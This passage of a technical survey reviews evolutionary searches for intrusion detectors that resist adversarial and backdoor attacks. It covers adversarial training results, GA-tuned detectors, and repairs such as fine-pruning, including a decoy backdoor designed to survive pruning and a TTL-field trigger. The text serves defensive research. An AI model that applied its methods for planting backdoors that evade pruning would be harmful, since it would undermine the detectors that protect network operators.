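| Weight on clean accuracy | Best candidate |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | C |
| 0.75 to 0.930 | B |
| 0.930 to 0.9375 | A |
| Above 0.9375 | D |

The right weight is hard to know in advance. A defender who set it by how often attacked flows occur in real traffic would put almost all the weight on clean accuracy and select D, the least robust candidate.

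Multi-objective selection postpones this decision. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The algorithm prefers candidates that no other candidate dominates. None of the four original candidates dominates another, because those that do better under attack do worse on clean traffic. This method would therefore keep A and D, which the single score discarded.

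The first child, at (0.92, 0.78), dominates C because it is better on both measures. That leaves five non-dominated candidates (A, B, D and the two children) for four places. A common tie-break keeps the extremes and drops the candidate whose neighbours are closest. Here that is B, by a narrow margin, which was one of the two parents under the single score. The search ends with a range of detectors, and the defender can, for example, pick the most robust one with clean accuracy above 0.95.

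Choosing detectors for good trade-offs doesn't guarantee that they behave differently. Two detectors could also have the same pair of scores but miss entirely different attacks. Dong and colleagues describe quality-diversity methods, which group candidates by behaviour and keep a strong one in each group. This could help a defender who wants several detectors to vote, since an attack that fools one may fail on the others.

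Adding objectives also weakens selection. A defender worried about both gradient attacks and backdoors might add a third measure, the success rate of a test trigger. A candidate is then dominated only if another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. With each added measure, fewer candidates are dominated and the algorithm relies more on its tie-break.

### What the search costs

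If the population has $N$ candidates and the search runs for $G$ generations, the total cost is roughly

$$N \times G \times (t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{attack}}),$$

where the two times are those needed to train and to attack one candidate. With 50 candidates, 40 generations, ten minutes of training and one minute of attack, the defender trains 2,000 detectors and the search takes 22,000 minutes, or about 15 days on one machine. The candidates in a generation don't depend on one another, so 50 machines could finish in a little over seven hours, though they would use the same amount of computation in total.

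If adversarial training runs ten steps of PGD on every batch, each update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. Training a candidate then takes about 110 minutes, and the search takes about five months on one machine. A search over repairs can be much faster because removing neurons requires no retraining. If each repaired network takes five seconds to test, testing 2,000 of them takes less than three hours.

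Dong and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the computation needed to evaluate candidates. A fast surrogate model, trained on the scores of earlier candidates, can predict the fitness of new ones so that only the promising ones get a full test. A two-level search evaluates most candidates roughly and reserves a slower, more accurate evaluation for a few. For instance, the defender could train every candidate for two passes over the data and continue to ten passes only with the best. Both methods can discard good candidates if the predicted or rough score ranks them too low.

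Replacing PGD with FGSM in the fitness function also saves time, but a candidate can then score well by defeating FGSM alone.

The attack can also evolve along with the defence. Dong and colleagues call this co-evolution, in which a population of attacks and a population of defences are each scored against the current version of the other. Testing 50 detectors against 50 sets of altered flows requires 2,500 tests per generation, which takes little compute compared with training. Because both populations change at the same time, a rising score for the detectors may only mean that the attacks got worse.

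A genetic algorithm (GA) that trains 2,000 detectors will usually find a better one than an engineer who trains five. A fair comparison needs a random search that also trains 2,000 detectors, because only that can separate the value of selection and recombination from the value of trying more candidates. Nazzal and colleagues left open whether selection and recombination improve the search for backdoor triggers, and the same question applies to evolved defences.

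### Tuning a detector for accuracy

Older uses of GAs in intrusion detection aim only to detect ordinary attacks better. Li, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Intrusion detection for IoT based on improved genetic algorithm and deep belief*, used one to choose the shape of a deep belief network. The layers of such a network are first trained one at a time without labels, and the network then goes through ordinary training with labels. They argued that a network that detects one type of attack well may do badly on another, especially a rare one, so they used the GA to find a separate design for each attack type in NSL-KDD.

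The genetic algorithm encodes each network design in 18 bits, six for each of up to three hidden layers. The string 001010 000110 000000 stands for a layer of 10 neurons, a layer of 6, and no third layer. Allowing 2 to 40 neurons per layer gives 60,879 possible designs. If each took ten minutes to train, trying them all would take more than a year.

With a binary encoding, flipping a single bit can change a network slightly or drastically, depending on the bit's position. If the last bit of the first layer's size flips, 10 neurons become 11. If the first bit flips, 10 become 42, which is above the limit, so the search has to correct or discard that design.

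Parent selection uses a "roulette wheel", in which a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness. In the worked example, the chances would be 22% for A, 29% for B, 30% for C and 19% for D, so the better candidates have only a slight advantage. Four draws would miss C, the best candidate, 23% of the time. Li and colleagues send the best candidate straight to the next stage and use the wheel only for the rest. After each mutation, they also compare the best current candidate with the best one found so far. If the earlier one was better, it replaces the worst member of the population.

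They also changed the recombination step. The wheel often selects the same design several times in a row, and swapping parts between identical parents changes nothing. So in a population of $n$, they pair the first candidate with number $n/2+1$, the second with $n/2+2$, and so on. When one parent has more layers than the other, the parents exchange only a layer that both have, so neither resulting network has an empty layer in the middle.

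The fitness function is

$$f = w_1\,p + w_2\,l + w_3\,(1-\sigma^*).$$

Here $p$ is the network's accuracy, the share of records it classifies correctly. Li and colleagues call it the detection rate, but their formula also counts correctly classified benign records. The term $l$ rewards designs with fewer layers, and $\sigma^*$ measures how unequal the layer sizes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms favour compact networks that are quick and easy to train.

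None of the three terms measures what happens under attack. Two designs with equal accuracy and the same shape get the same score even if FGSM succeeds against only one of them. The reward for fewer layers may help, since elShehaby and Matrawy found that gradient attacks succeeded least often on networks with one hidden layer. But Li and colleagues included it to shorten training, and their search would still choose a deeper network if it were accurate enough.

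This kind of tuning is still common. *Genetic Algorithm based hyperparameter tuned CNN for identifying IoT intrusions* (Alexander and Pradeep Mohan Kumar, 2024) uses a GA to set the training options of a convolutional network that monitors connected devices. *Integrated Genetic Algorithm and Deep Learning Approach for Effective Cyber-Attack Detection* (Alkhafaji, Viana and Al-Sherbaz, 2024) combines a GA with deep learning to detect and classify attacks on industrial devices.

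Making such a tuner search for robustness mainly means adding the detector's performance under attack to the fitness function. Evolutionary searches with that aim were rare in the early literature. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* covers 61 studies found in a September 2021 search. About a quarter of them proposed or tested defences, most of which came from image recognition, such as adversarial training, feature reduction and ensembles. The defence closest to a GA trained a detector with a method modelled on how bees search for food, which raised the F1 score for denial-of-service traffic under JSMA from 25.89% to 44.65%. The comparison detector was a different type of network, so the gain may not come from the search method.

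### The defence proposed by Alrawashdeh and Goldsmith

Alrawashdeh and Goldsmith (2020) published *Optimizing Deep Learning Based Intrusion Detection Systems Defense*. As the rest of its long title indicates, the paper proposes a defence that a genetic algorithm optimises against both white-box and backdoor attacks, whereas most defences address only one of them.

The eight-page paper appeared at the IEEE's Applied Imagery Pattern Recognition workshop, held in Washington from 13 to 15 October 2020. The theme that year was trusted computing, privacy and the security of multimedia, which may explain why an imagery workshop included research on network traffic. CAE Community's announcement, *49th Annual IEEE AIPR 2020*, listed attacks on machine learning and defences against them among the topics.

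The public record contains little beyond that. The entry in the bibliographic database Researchr gives the title, dates and page numbers, with a note that the Alrawashdeh and Goldsmith abstract is missing. Judging by the title, the candidates in the search could have been evolved training flows, network designs, training settings or lists of neurons to remove. It is also unclear whether a single search dealt with both attacks, how the fitness function measured resistance to a backdoor, and which dataset the experiments used. The record has no figures for accuracy or attack success, so it doesn't show whether the defence works.

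The first author's earlier research doesn't settle these points. According to his curriculum vitae, Alrawashdeh completed a doctorate at the University of Cincinnati in 2018 on training deep-learning intrusion detectors with hardware support, for embedded devices with limited resources. His conference papers up to that year concern the speed and accuracy of detectors, and cover faster activation functions, deep belief networks and implementations on programmable chips. Neither adversarial attacks nor genetic algorithms appear in their titles.

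Alrawashdeh and Goldsmith published a companion paper in 2020 at ISTAS, the IEEE's International Symposium on Technology and Society. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* describes neither paper in its section on defences, although its search of five databases took place eleven months after the Washington workshop. The omission is little evidence about the quality of the work, because the search terms included "network intrusion detection" and the workshop paper's title has only "intrusion detection systems".

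To check the two papers independently, a researcher would first need the encoding and the fitness function, including the strength of the gradient attack and the trigger used in the experiments. They would then need to measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate before and after each attack, and compare the genetic algorithm with a random search that uses the same number of training runs.

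## Evolved training examples and network designs against gradient attacks

An evolutionary search for a hardened detector has to compete with adversarial training, which trains one detector instead of a population of candidates. Researchers have tried to improve on adversarial training by evolving the altered training examples, the attacks used in each phase of training, or the network's design.

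### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the flows as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has changed them:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the worst permitted change to each flow for the current weights, and in the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights to reduce the resulting loss. Since intruders gain nothing by disguising benign traffic, the defender can set $\delta_i = 0$ for benign flows.

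No formula gives the inner maximum for a network with hidden layers, so the training loop approximates it. For each batch of flows, it runs several steps of PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered flows (often together with the loss on the originals), and updates the weights once. It then discards the altered flows, because the updated network has different weak points.

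The logistic detector with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ shows why this training can lower clean accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the worst change lowers the malicious flow's logit from 0.7 to $-0.175$, so training must reduce a loss of 0.78 instead of 0.40. It can do this by raising the detector's bias. An increase of 0.875 cancels the attack completely, but it also raises every benign flow's logit by the same amount. A benign flow with a logit of $-0.5$ would move to 0.375 and cause a false alarm. Training can also shrink the weights, which limits how much the attacker can change the logit but makes the two classes harder to tell apart.

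In *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023) consider adversarial training a poor fit for intrusion detection because of such false alarms. On a network carrying 5,000 flows per second, one extra percentage point in the false-positive rate means about 50 more false alarms per second. They also argue that attack traffic is hard to obtain, so keeping the detector up to date would take a lot of resources. Their system adds a filter that looks for altered flows and passes them to a second, simpler model that the attacks transfer to poorly. The system's accuracy stayed above 70% under attacks that cut an undefended detector's accuracy to as little as 17.9%.

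### Results on UNSW-NB15

AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019), in *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization*, measured both the benefit and some of the drawbacks of training on adversarial examples. Their network had three hidden layers and took 28 features from UNSW-NB15 as input. They trained one detector on clean flows and each of four others on malicious flows altered by a different gradient attack. Two of the attacks, dFGSM and rFGSM, are multi-step versions of FGSM that differ in how they round. The other two, BGA and BCA, come from research on malware detectors with binary features.

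The researchers then ran all four attacks against all five detectors. They repeated the experiment using a network input of 16 principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original features. The evasion rate in the table is the attack success rate, and the ranges cover the four attacks.

| Training flows | Evasion rate, 28 features | False-positive rate | Evasion rate, 16 components | False-positive rate |
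|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 64.4–100% | 5.9% | 98.0–100% | 7.2% |
| Altered by dFGSM | 15.7–23.0% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| Altered by rFGSM | 19.1–28.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Altered by BGA | 21.3–22.6% | 3.7% | 2.9–3.0% | 10.4% |
| Altered by BCA | 18.9–24.2% | 3.9% | 4.6–5.0% | 8.1% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal in both experiments. With 28 features, the hardened detectors under attack did roughly as well as the detector trained on clean flows did without an attack, when it missed 18.4% of malicious flows. Training against one attack also protected against the other three, although all four follow the same kind of gradient.

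The false-positive rates only partly support Yuan and colleagues. With 28 features, three of the four hardened detectors raised fewer false alarms than the undefended one, but with 16 components, all four raised more. The detector trained on BGA, which had the lowest evasion rate, had a false-positive rate of 10.4%, compared with 7.2% for the undefended detector. In the earlier example of a million flows, that difference would add about 32,000 false alarms.

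The hardened detectors with 28 features have overall accuracies of 86.3% to 87.4%, compared with 87.2% for the undefended one. The hardened detectors' figures are probably accuracies under attack, because combining each detector's false-positive rate with its miss rate on altered flows reproduces them. The results omit recall on unaltered malicious flows, so it is unclear how hardening affects accuracy when there is no attack.

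AbouKhamis and colleagues credit the lower evasion rates in the second experiment to the principal components, but they also changed the layer sizes, the learning rate and the batch size, so the cause is uncertain. Each hardened detector in that experiment had almost the same evasion rate under all four attacks, and the one trained on rFGSM had a rate of exactly 3.8% each time. This could mean that the network resists changes in every direction, or that its gradients had stopped being useful and all four attacks got stuck. Because all four attacks rely on gradients, the results are consistent with both explanations.

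### What APELID+ hardened

Nguyen and colleagues report that, in tests on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, combined attacks reduced the accuracy of the APELID ensemble to 63.26%, while APELID+, a hardened version, kept 98.73%. APELID+ took 20% to 30% longer to train.

Only the four tree-based models received adversarial training. Trees have no gradient, so the altered flows came from two attacks that only query the model. HopSkipJump uses just the predicted class. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the slope for feature $j$ by querying the model with slightly higher and lower values:

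$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_j) - g(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

where $g$ is computed from the model's scores, $e_j$ changes only feature $j$, and $h$ is a small step. For each of the 12 traffic classes, Nguyen and colleagues added 7,000 flows from each attack, which doubled the training set to 336,000 flows. The accuracy of one of the tree models under HopSkipJump rose from 1.19% to 98.76%.

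The neural network got a different defence, feature squeezing, which rounds each input to 5 bits. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, its 32 levels lie about 0.03 apart, and rounding removes many smaller changes. The network's accuracy was 97.69% on clean flows and under both FGSM and JSMA, but 82.24% under PGD. The unchanged accuracy is plausible for tiny FGSM steps but surprising for JSMA, which usually makes large changes to a few features that rounding should not remove. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of adversarial training for the neural network limits its resistance to gradient attacks. Since the network has only a tenth of the ensemble's vote, the 98.73% is weak evidence of how to harden a neural detector.

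It is also unclear what the combined test measured. APELID+ scored between 99.92% and 99.98% on each of the seven attacks separately. If the combined set pooled those altered flows, its accuracy would have been in the same range, but it was lower. Some flows may have gone through several attacks in turn. Benign flows made up only 14% of the test set, so a false-positive rate of 5% would have reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

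APELID+ had slightly higher clean accuracy than APELID (99.96% versus 99.70%). Adversarial training therefore did not visibly reduce overall accuracy for tree models on this dataset, although the published scores do not include the false-positive rate.

### GAOR: a genetic algorithm for tree-based detectors

Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, aimed to improve adversarial training for a random forest and XGBoost by evolving better altered flows. XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They started from A2PM, an existing generator of altered flows that keeps each feature within the range of values seen for its class and uses only combinations of categories that occur in the data. A2PM selects features by adding or removing one at a time. Thompson and Suomalainen argued that a genetic algorithm would be less likely to get stuck because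 it compares many feature subsets at once.

Their article describes the evolved candidates as altered flows in some places and as model settings in others, but the published implementation evolves subsets of features. A candidate is a list with one yes-or-no entry per feature. Its fitness is the accuracy of a random forest that uses only the chosen features, measured by five-fold cross-validation. This method divides the training data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. The score involves no altered flows, so the search doesn't select for features that are hard to attack. Thompson and Suomalainen say that they optimised for detection accuracy and suggest a fitness function based on robustness as future work.

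The search was also small, with ten candidates, ten generations, a 5% chance of recombination and a 1% chance of mutation. If those chances apply to each pair and each candidate, as is usual, a generation produces on average 0.6 new subsets and copies the rest. The whole search would then have tried ten random subsets and about six others. Choosing the best of 16 random subsets would have taken about the same computation, but the study doesn't include that comparison. The captions of some result plots give other recombination and mutation rates, so the searches behind those plots may have tried more subsets.

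Thompson and Suomalainen used two datasets. They call one CIC-IDS2019, but they describe it as covering 25 users recorded in July 2017, which matches CIC-IDS2017. The other, 5G-NIDD, comes from a 5G test network in Oulu, Finland. On the first dataset, the genetic algorithm reduced the random forest's list of important features from 40 to 29 and XGBoost's from 13 to 8.

Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.93% to 99.94% for the random forest and from 99.96% to 99.95% for XGBoost. A neural network, tested only on clean data, dropped from 99.62% to 99.53%. To measure robustness, the researchers made two sets of altered flows with ZOO, one by querying an XGBoost model and the other by querying LightGBM, another tree-based model.

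| Detector | Accuracy on ZOO flows made with XGBoost | Accuracy on ZOO flows made with LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 40% |
| Random forest with GAOR | 60% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 80% |
| XGBoost with GAOR | 40% | 100% |

GAOR reduced accuracy under attack in three of the four cases, and the average over all four fell from 80% to 55%. Thompson and Suomalainen conclude that a genetic algorithm may improve robustness but lowers detection accuracy. But in their results, the tree models lost almost no clean accuracy, and robustness mostly fell. Having fewer features may have contributed to the lower robustness, as elShehaby and Matrawy suggested for their 12-feature networks.

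These robustness figures are very weak evidence either way. All of them are multiples of 20%, as they would be if each test used only five flows, and in that case a single flow would separate 80% from 100%. A control with no model scored 100% on one set and 0% on the other. A constant answer would get those scores if every flow in the first set had that label and no flow in the second did. A detector could then do well on either set by always giving the same answer.

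### EMO-GAT: evolving the mix of attack examples

Training against one attack can leave a detector open to another, so a defender may want to train on examples of both FGSM and JSMA. EMO-GAT uses a genetic algorithm to choose the mix.

Dong and colleagues describe each candidate in EMO-GAT as a mask that selects which altered examples go into the training set, and so also sets the proportion from each attack. The search has two objectives, accuracy under each of the two attacks, both with a penalty for lost clean accuracy. It uses NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective algorithm, so it produces a range of models that balance the two kinds of robustness differently.

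For an intrusion detector, the pool might contain 5,000 flows altered by FGSM and 5,000 altered by JSMA. A mask then has 10,000 bits, and flipping one adds or removes a single flow, which hardly affects the trained network. Random starting weights could easily change the score more than that, so the score would give selection very little information about individual flows.

Changing the proportions would probably have a larger effect, but a defender could tune them without evolution. Eleven training runs could test every mix from 0% to 100% FGSM in steps of ten percentage points. To justify the search, an evolved mask would have to beat randomly chosen examples in the same proportions, which would show that the choice of examples matters. Dong and colleagues mention no test of EMO-GAT on network traffic.

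### TRG-ASO: evolving the attack used in each phase of training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same attack settings throughout. Early on, the network can barely classify clean inputs, so a strong attack may make the task too hard to learn. Later, an attack that was once challenging may no longer raise the loss much. TRG-ASO uses a genetic algorithm to adjust the attack as the network improves.

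According to Dong and colleagues, each candidate is a PGD configuration, a set of attack settings such as the size and number of steps. The algorithm searches for a suitable configuration in each phase of training. A configuration gets a high fitness score if training with it lowers the network's loss on both attacked and clean examples. The record of these scores also helps determine when to stop training, before the network overfits.

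In experiments, models trained with TRG-ASO were more robust and converged faster than those from standard adversarial training. Gains in robustness still came with losses in clean accuracy, especially from the middle of training onwards. An evolved schedule can reach a better point in this trade-off but does not remove it.

Faster convergence does not necessarily mean less computation. If the search compares ten configurations, each with ten PGD steps and one trial update, one round takes 110 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for an ordinary adversarial update. Counting only passes over the data would hide this difference, so a fair comparison would give the standard method the same number of gradient computations.

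The search would also have to outperform a hand-set schedule. The improved method in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) repeats a three-epoch cycle (an epoch is one pass over the data). The first epoch trains on blends of pairs of clean examples, the second uses a single-step attack, and the third uses a multi-step attack whose number of steps grows as training progresses. When the strongest attack has ten steps, the cycle averages fewer than five gradient computations per update, less than half as many as using ten-step PGD throughout. If TRG-ASO finds a schedule that also moves from weak to strong attacks, much of its benefit may be available without a search.

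Dong and colleagues do not mention any tests of TRG-ASO on intrusion detectors. The method could work on network flows, but which settings are useful would depend on how the detector scales its features.

### MORAS: evolving a design against several attacks

An evolutionary search can also look for network designs that are harder to attack. MORAS, the method in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures* (2021), looks for designs with high accuracy on clean data and low error under five well-known attacks.

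Running all five attacks on every candidate would take a lot of computation, so MORAS runs one randomly chosen attack on each new design and normalises the error to account for differences in attack strength. Suppose FGSM causes an error of 25% on a typical network and PGD causes 70%. A design with a 30% error under FGSM is then worse than average, while one with a 60% error under PGD is better than average, although its raw error is twice as high. A design can still score well by luck if it is tested against an attack that it happens to resist.

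After the search, the researchers fully trained all the non-dominated designs against randomly chosen attacks. These designs beat widely used networks under several attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Comparison with designs drawn at random from the same search space is a stronger test of the search, because the space may contain many good designs.

A successor called MORAS-SH reduces the computation further. Dong and colleagues explain that its candidates share weights instead of each training a full set from scratch. The search also uses a surrogate model's prediction as a third objective, alongside the quick estimates of error on clean and attacked inputs.

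*ResNet-GA*, by Wang, Liao and Liu, also comes from image recognition. It uses a genetic algorithm to adapt residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their input back to their output, so that the network resists different kinds of attack.

### NERO-Net: a design that resists attacks without adversarial training

Adversarial training can make it hard to tell how much a network's design contributes to its robustness, so Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) left it out of their search in *NERO-Net* and trained every candidate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each candidate specifies a network's layers, the connections between them, and training settings such as the learning rate. In each generation, the algorithm makes four mutated copies of a single parent and keeps the best. It doesn't recombine candidates, so it is an evolution strategy rather than a genetic algorithm in the strict sense.

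The fitness function is a weighted harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and accuracy under FGSM, $A$:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}.$$

Valentim and colleagues compute $A$ only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. They set $\beta = 4$, which gives clean accuracy 16 times the weight of attacked accuracy. The best network in the search had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, for a fitness of 0.798. A network with $C = 0.80$ and $A = 0.60$ would score only 0.785, even though it would resist FGSM almost twice as often.

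Early trials produced networks that gave nearly every image the same label. Such a network classifies few images correctly, but attacks rarely change those correct answers, so $A$ is high. Valentim and colleagues now penalise any network that assigns more than $100(1 - 1/N)\%$ of images to one class, where $N$ is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%. The rule wouldn't work for a detector with two classes, because the limit would be 50% and any network that didn't split its answers exactly in half would be penalised.

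The researchers chose FGSM because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to almost zero, which would leave no basis for selecting among them. Their final tests show the drawback of that choice. The comparison network is NSGA-Net, an existing design that they used as the starting point of the search. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four strong attacks. The table's accuracies under attack cover only images that the network classified correctly without an attack.

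| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net, clean images | 95.55% | 39.73% | 0.00% | – |
| NERO-Net, clean images | 93.47% | 47.88% | 0.13% | – |
| NSGA-Net, adversarial training | 84.89% | 64.93% | 50.75% | 47.13% |
| NERO-Net, adversarial training | 84.08% | 60.09% | 44.69% | 40.40% |

Without adversarial training, the evolved design gained eight percentage points under FGSM, the attack used in its fitness function, but PGD still fooled it almost every time. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call the network robust. With adversarial training, the starting design was more robust than the evolved one under every attack in the table. It also has fewer parameters, 3.37 million compared with 26.72 million.

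Valentim and colleagues suspect that the larger network needed more training and different settings. They note that it did better when the limit applied to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Under that limit, its accuracy after adversarial training was 70.98% against the two main parts of AutoAttack, compared with 60.79% for the starting design. The search wasn't aimed at this advantage, so it is hard to say whether it came from selection or from the network's larger size.

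For an intrusion detector, these results are mainly evidence against using a single-step attack as the fitness test. They are weaker evidence about which designs would work, because the search space consists of convolutional layers for images, and a flow record has no neighbouring pixels.

### Giving every method the same compute

A fair test of an evolved detector must compare it with random search over the same number of candidates and with adversarial training that uses the same amount of computation.

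Suppose a detector trains for ten epochs on a million flows in batches of 100. This takes 100,000 gradient computations. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes 11 times as many, or 1.1 million. A search that trains 2,000 candidates on clean flows takes 200 million, not counting the attacks on them. That is enough computation for about 180 runs of adversarial training, which could cover six values of $\varepsilon$ and five network shapes with six random starts each. The evaluation should compare the evolved detector with the best of those 180 runs, chosen on validation flows.

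NERO-Net comes closest to the comparison with adversarial training. Its five runs trained 2,000 networks for 10 to 30 minutes each, or roughly 330 to 1,000 hours in total. This is far more computation than one adversarial training run of the starting network. The adversarially trained network still did better on the kind of limit that the search targeted. Valentim and colleagues did not compare selection with random mutation, so the gain under FGSM could have come from trying many variants.

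Dong and colleagues find the same weakness across studies of evolutionary attacks, which often change the representation, the fitness function and the query budget together. This makes it hard to tell what evolution itself contributes. They call for benchmarks that measure robustness, ordinary performance and search effort under the same evaluation budget. Such a test would need less computation for flow detectors than for image networks, because a feed-forward network with a few hundred neurons per layer has far fewer weights than NERO-Net's 26.72 million.

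## Finding and removing a backdoor, with and without evolutionary search

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually has the trained detector and some clean traffic, but not the trigger. Accuracy on clean traffic doesn't reveal a backdoor, and the defender can't measure the attack success rate without triggered flows. The simplest repairs therefore change the network without looking for the trigger.

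### Pruning, fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activate neurons that clean images leave inactive. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this observation to repair backdoored networks. To prune the network, the defender runs clean inputs through it, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount (4% in the paper's tests).

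The hidden unit $\max(0, x_t - 5)$, which carried the backdoor in the earlier example, would be among the first removed. The trigger feature $x_t$ is close to 0 in clean flows, so the unit's average activation on them is zero. Removing the unit removes the backdoor without changing the score of any clean flow.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training on clean data with a small learning rate. It can't repair that unit. If a hidden unit computes $h = \max(0, w^\top x + b)$, the gradient for its weights is

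$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\cdot\mathbf{1}[w^\top x + b > 0]\cdot x,$$

which is zero whenever the unit is inactive. Clean flows never activate the unit, so fine-tuning leaves its weights as they were.

An attacker who controls training can exploit the pruning rule. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, pruned its inactive neurons, trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and put the pruned ones back as decoys. The defender then prunes the decoys first. On a face-recognition network, pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. But this backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs also activate, so fine-tuning can change them. Fine-pruning therefore prunes first and then fine-tunes.

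The table gives attack success rates from three networks. "Decoy" marks the attack designed to defeat pruning.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Decoy | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Decoy | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
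| Traffic signs | Decoy | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Attack success rates on traffic signs stayed higher, partly because any wrong answer counted as a success in that attack. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that the repair will hold, since an attacker might find starting weights that keep the backdoor in place after fine-tuning.

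### The same repairs on intrusion detectors

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl and colleagues tried these repairs on the neural detectors they had backdoored through variation in the TTL field. They used a clean validation set a quarter the size of the training set. They pruned the least active neurons across all layers, then only in the last layer, then only in the first. The backdoor remained each time, and clean accuracy fell once they had removed too many neurons.

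To look for other causes, they ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, checked whether dropout was responsible, and reversed the backdoor so that it turned benign flows into alerts, in case the shortage of malicious flows was the problem. None of this removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning weakened it slightly, but only after more epochs than it had taken to train the detector.

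Bachl and colleagues then measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. If some neurons handled only the backdoor and others only ordinary traffic, the correlations would be close to 1 or 0. Many were in between, and the neurons that pruning removed first did not have especially high correlations, so most neurons apparently handled both.

Shared neurons explain why pruning failed, but they should have made fine-tuning easier, as they did against the decoy attack. The choice of trigger may explain why they didn't. The gradient above is proportional to the input $x$. TTL variation is almost always zero in clean traffic, which rescaling turns into about $-0.02$ in the earlier calculation, while a typical feature has a size of about 1. Fine-tuning on clean flows therefore barely changes the first-layer weights applied to the trigger. It also changes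 the later layers little, because the detector already classifies those flows correctly.

The one sign of success came from pruning part of the first layer and then fine-tuning for one epoch, which visibly weakened the backdoor, mainly on CIC-IDS2017. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their trigger and doubt that the method would work in general.

Random forests were easier to clean. Each decision tree in a forest sorts flows into end points called leaves, and each leaf gives a label. Bachl and colleagues removed only leaves labelled "benign", starting with those that clean validation flows used least. When leaves were used equally, they first removed those reached through fewer decisions. On UNSW-NB15 the backdoor's success rate approached zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed, and the repair still worked with 1% of the validation data.

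The forest's published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 3.4% of the flows were malicious. Classifying every flow as benign would have given 96.6% accuracy, so a forest that scores above 99% must still detect at least about 70% of the malicious flows.

On CIC-IDS2017 the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after pruning. Some ordinary flows in that dataset also have varying TTL values, so they use some of the same leaves as the triggered flows, and the pruning rule keeps those leaves.

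### Searching for the trigger one feature at a time

Bachl and colleagues had more success in finding the backdoor than in removing it from the neural network. They used partial dependence plots, which show how the average score changes when every flow gets the same value $w$ in feature $j$:

$$\text{PDP}_j(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta\big(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } w\big).$$

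The curve for TTL variation dropped sharply towards "benign" at certain low values, although this feature should hardly matter. The average TTL also had a strong effect, but because of an artefact in the datasets rather than poisoning. An analyst therefore has to decide which odd curves indicate an attack. Both kinds are worth fixing, since an intruder could exploit either.

A well-known automatic search, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest change that sends every image to a given class and flags a class for which that change is unusually small. Spelter and colleagues report that it does not transfer directly to intrusion detectors. They also avoided optimising all features together, because the features' different scales and meanings make such a search unstable. Their search tests one feature $j$ at a time:

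$$\min_\delta |\delta| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{share of flows classified as benign} \ge \tau,$$

with $\tau = 0.8$, for example. The changes can be additions, replacements or values drawn from benign flows.

The raw ranking is misleading. In the earlier test, the poisoned feature, backward packets per second, ranked only 21st. It needed a change of 4.0, while the top timing feature needed 0.48.

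Spelter and colleagues therefore built a clean comparison model by distillation, in which a new network with the same architecture learns to reproduce the expected behaviour on a small set of trusted data. The search runs on both networks. Let $D_j$ be the difference between the two smallest changes for feature $j$, and $A_j$ the difference between the two highest success rates, each divided by its largest value across all features. The score is

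$$\text{Score}_j = \frac{D_j + A_j + \sqrt{D_j^2 + A_j^2}}{3}.$$

When the poisoned feature was flow duration, it had $D = 1$ and $A = 0.88$, for a score of 1.07, and the next feature scored 0.67. In another test, the poisoned feature was the total gap between backward packets. It scored 0.89, but an unpoisoned feature, backward packets per second, scored 0.91. This result contradicts Spelter and colleagues' claim that the poisoned feature consistently scores significantly higher than the others. The two features are closely related, so an analyst using the ranking would still have looked at the right part of the traffic.

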